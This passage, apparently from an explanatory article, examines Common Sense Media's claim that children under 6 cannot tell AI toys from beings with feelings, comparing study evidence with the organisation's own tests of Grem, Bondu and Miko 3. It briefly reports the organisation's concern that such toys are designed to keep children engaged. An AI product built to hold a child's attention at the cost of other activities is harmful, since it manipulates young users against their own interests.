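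The claim that children under 6 can't tell the difference is easiest to defend if it is about feelings. Common Sense Media adds that a child may attribute emotions, real affection and human understanding to the toy. The children who met Fluffo did attribute many feelings to it, but those in another storytelling study denied that their AI partner could have any. So some young children probably do believe the toy has feelings, but the evidence doesn't show that children under 6 in general can't tell the difference.

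Common Sense Media's own tests don't show whether children believe the toys are social beings. Its testers used Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, which showed what the toys said but not how a four-year-old understood it. The organisation advises against AI toys for children 5 and under because it says the toys are designed to keep children engaged and take time away from better activities and relationships. Both reasons could be true even if every child knew the toys were machines.
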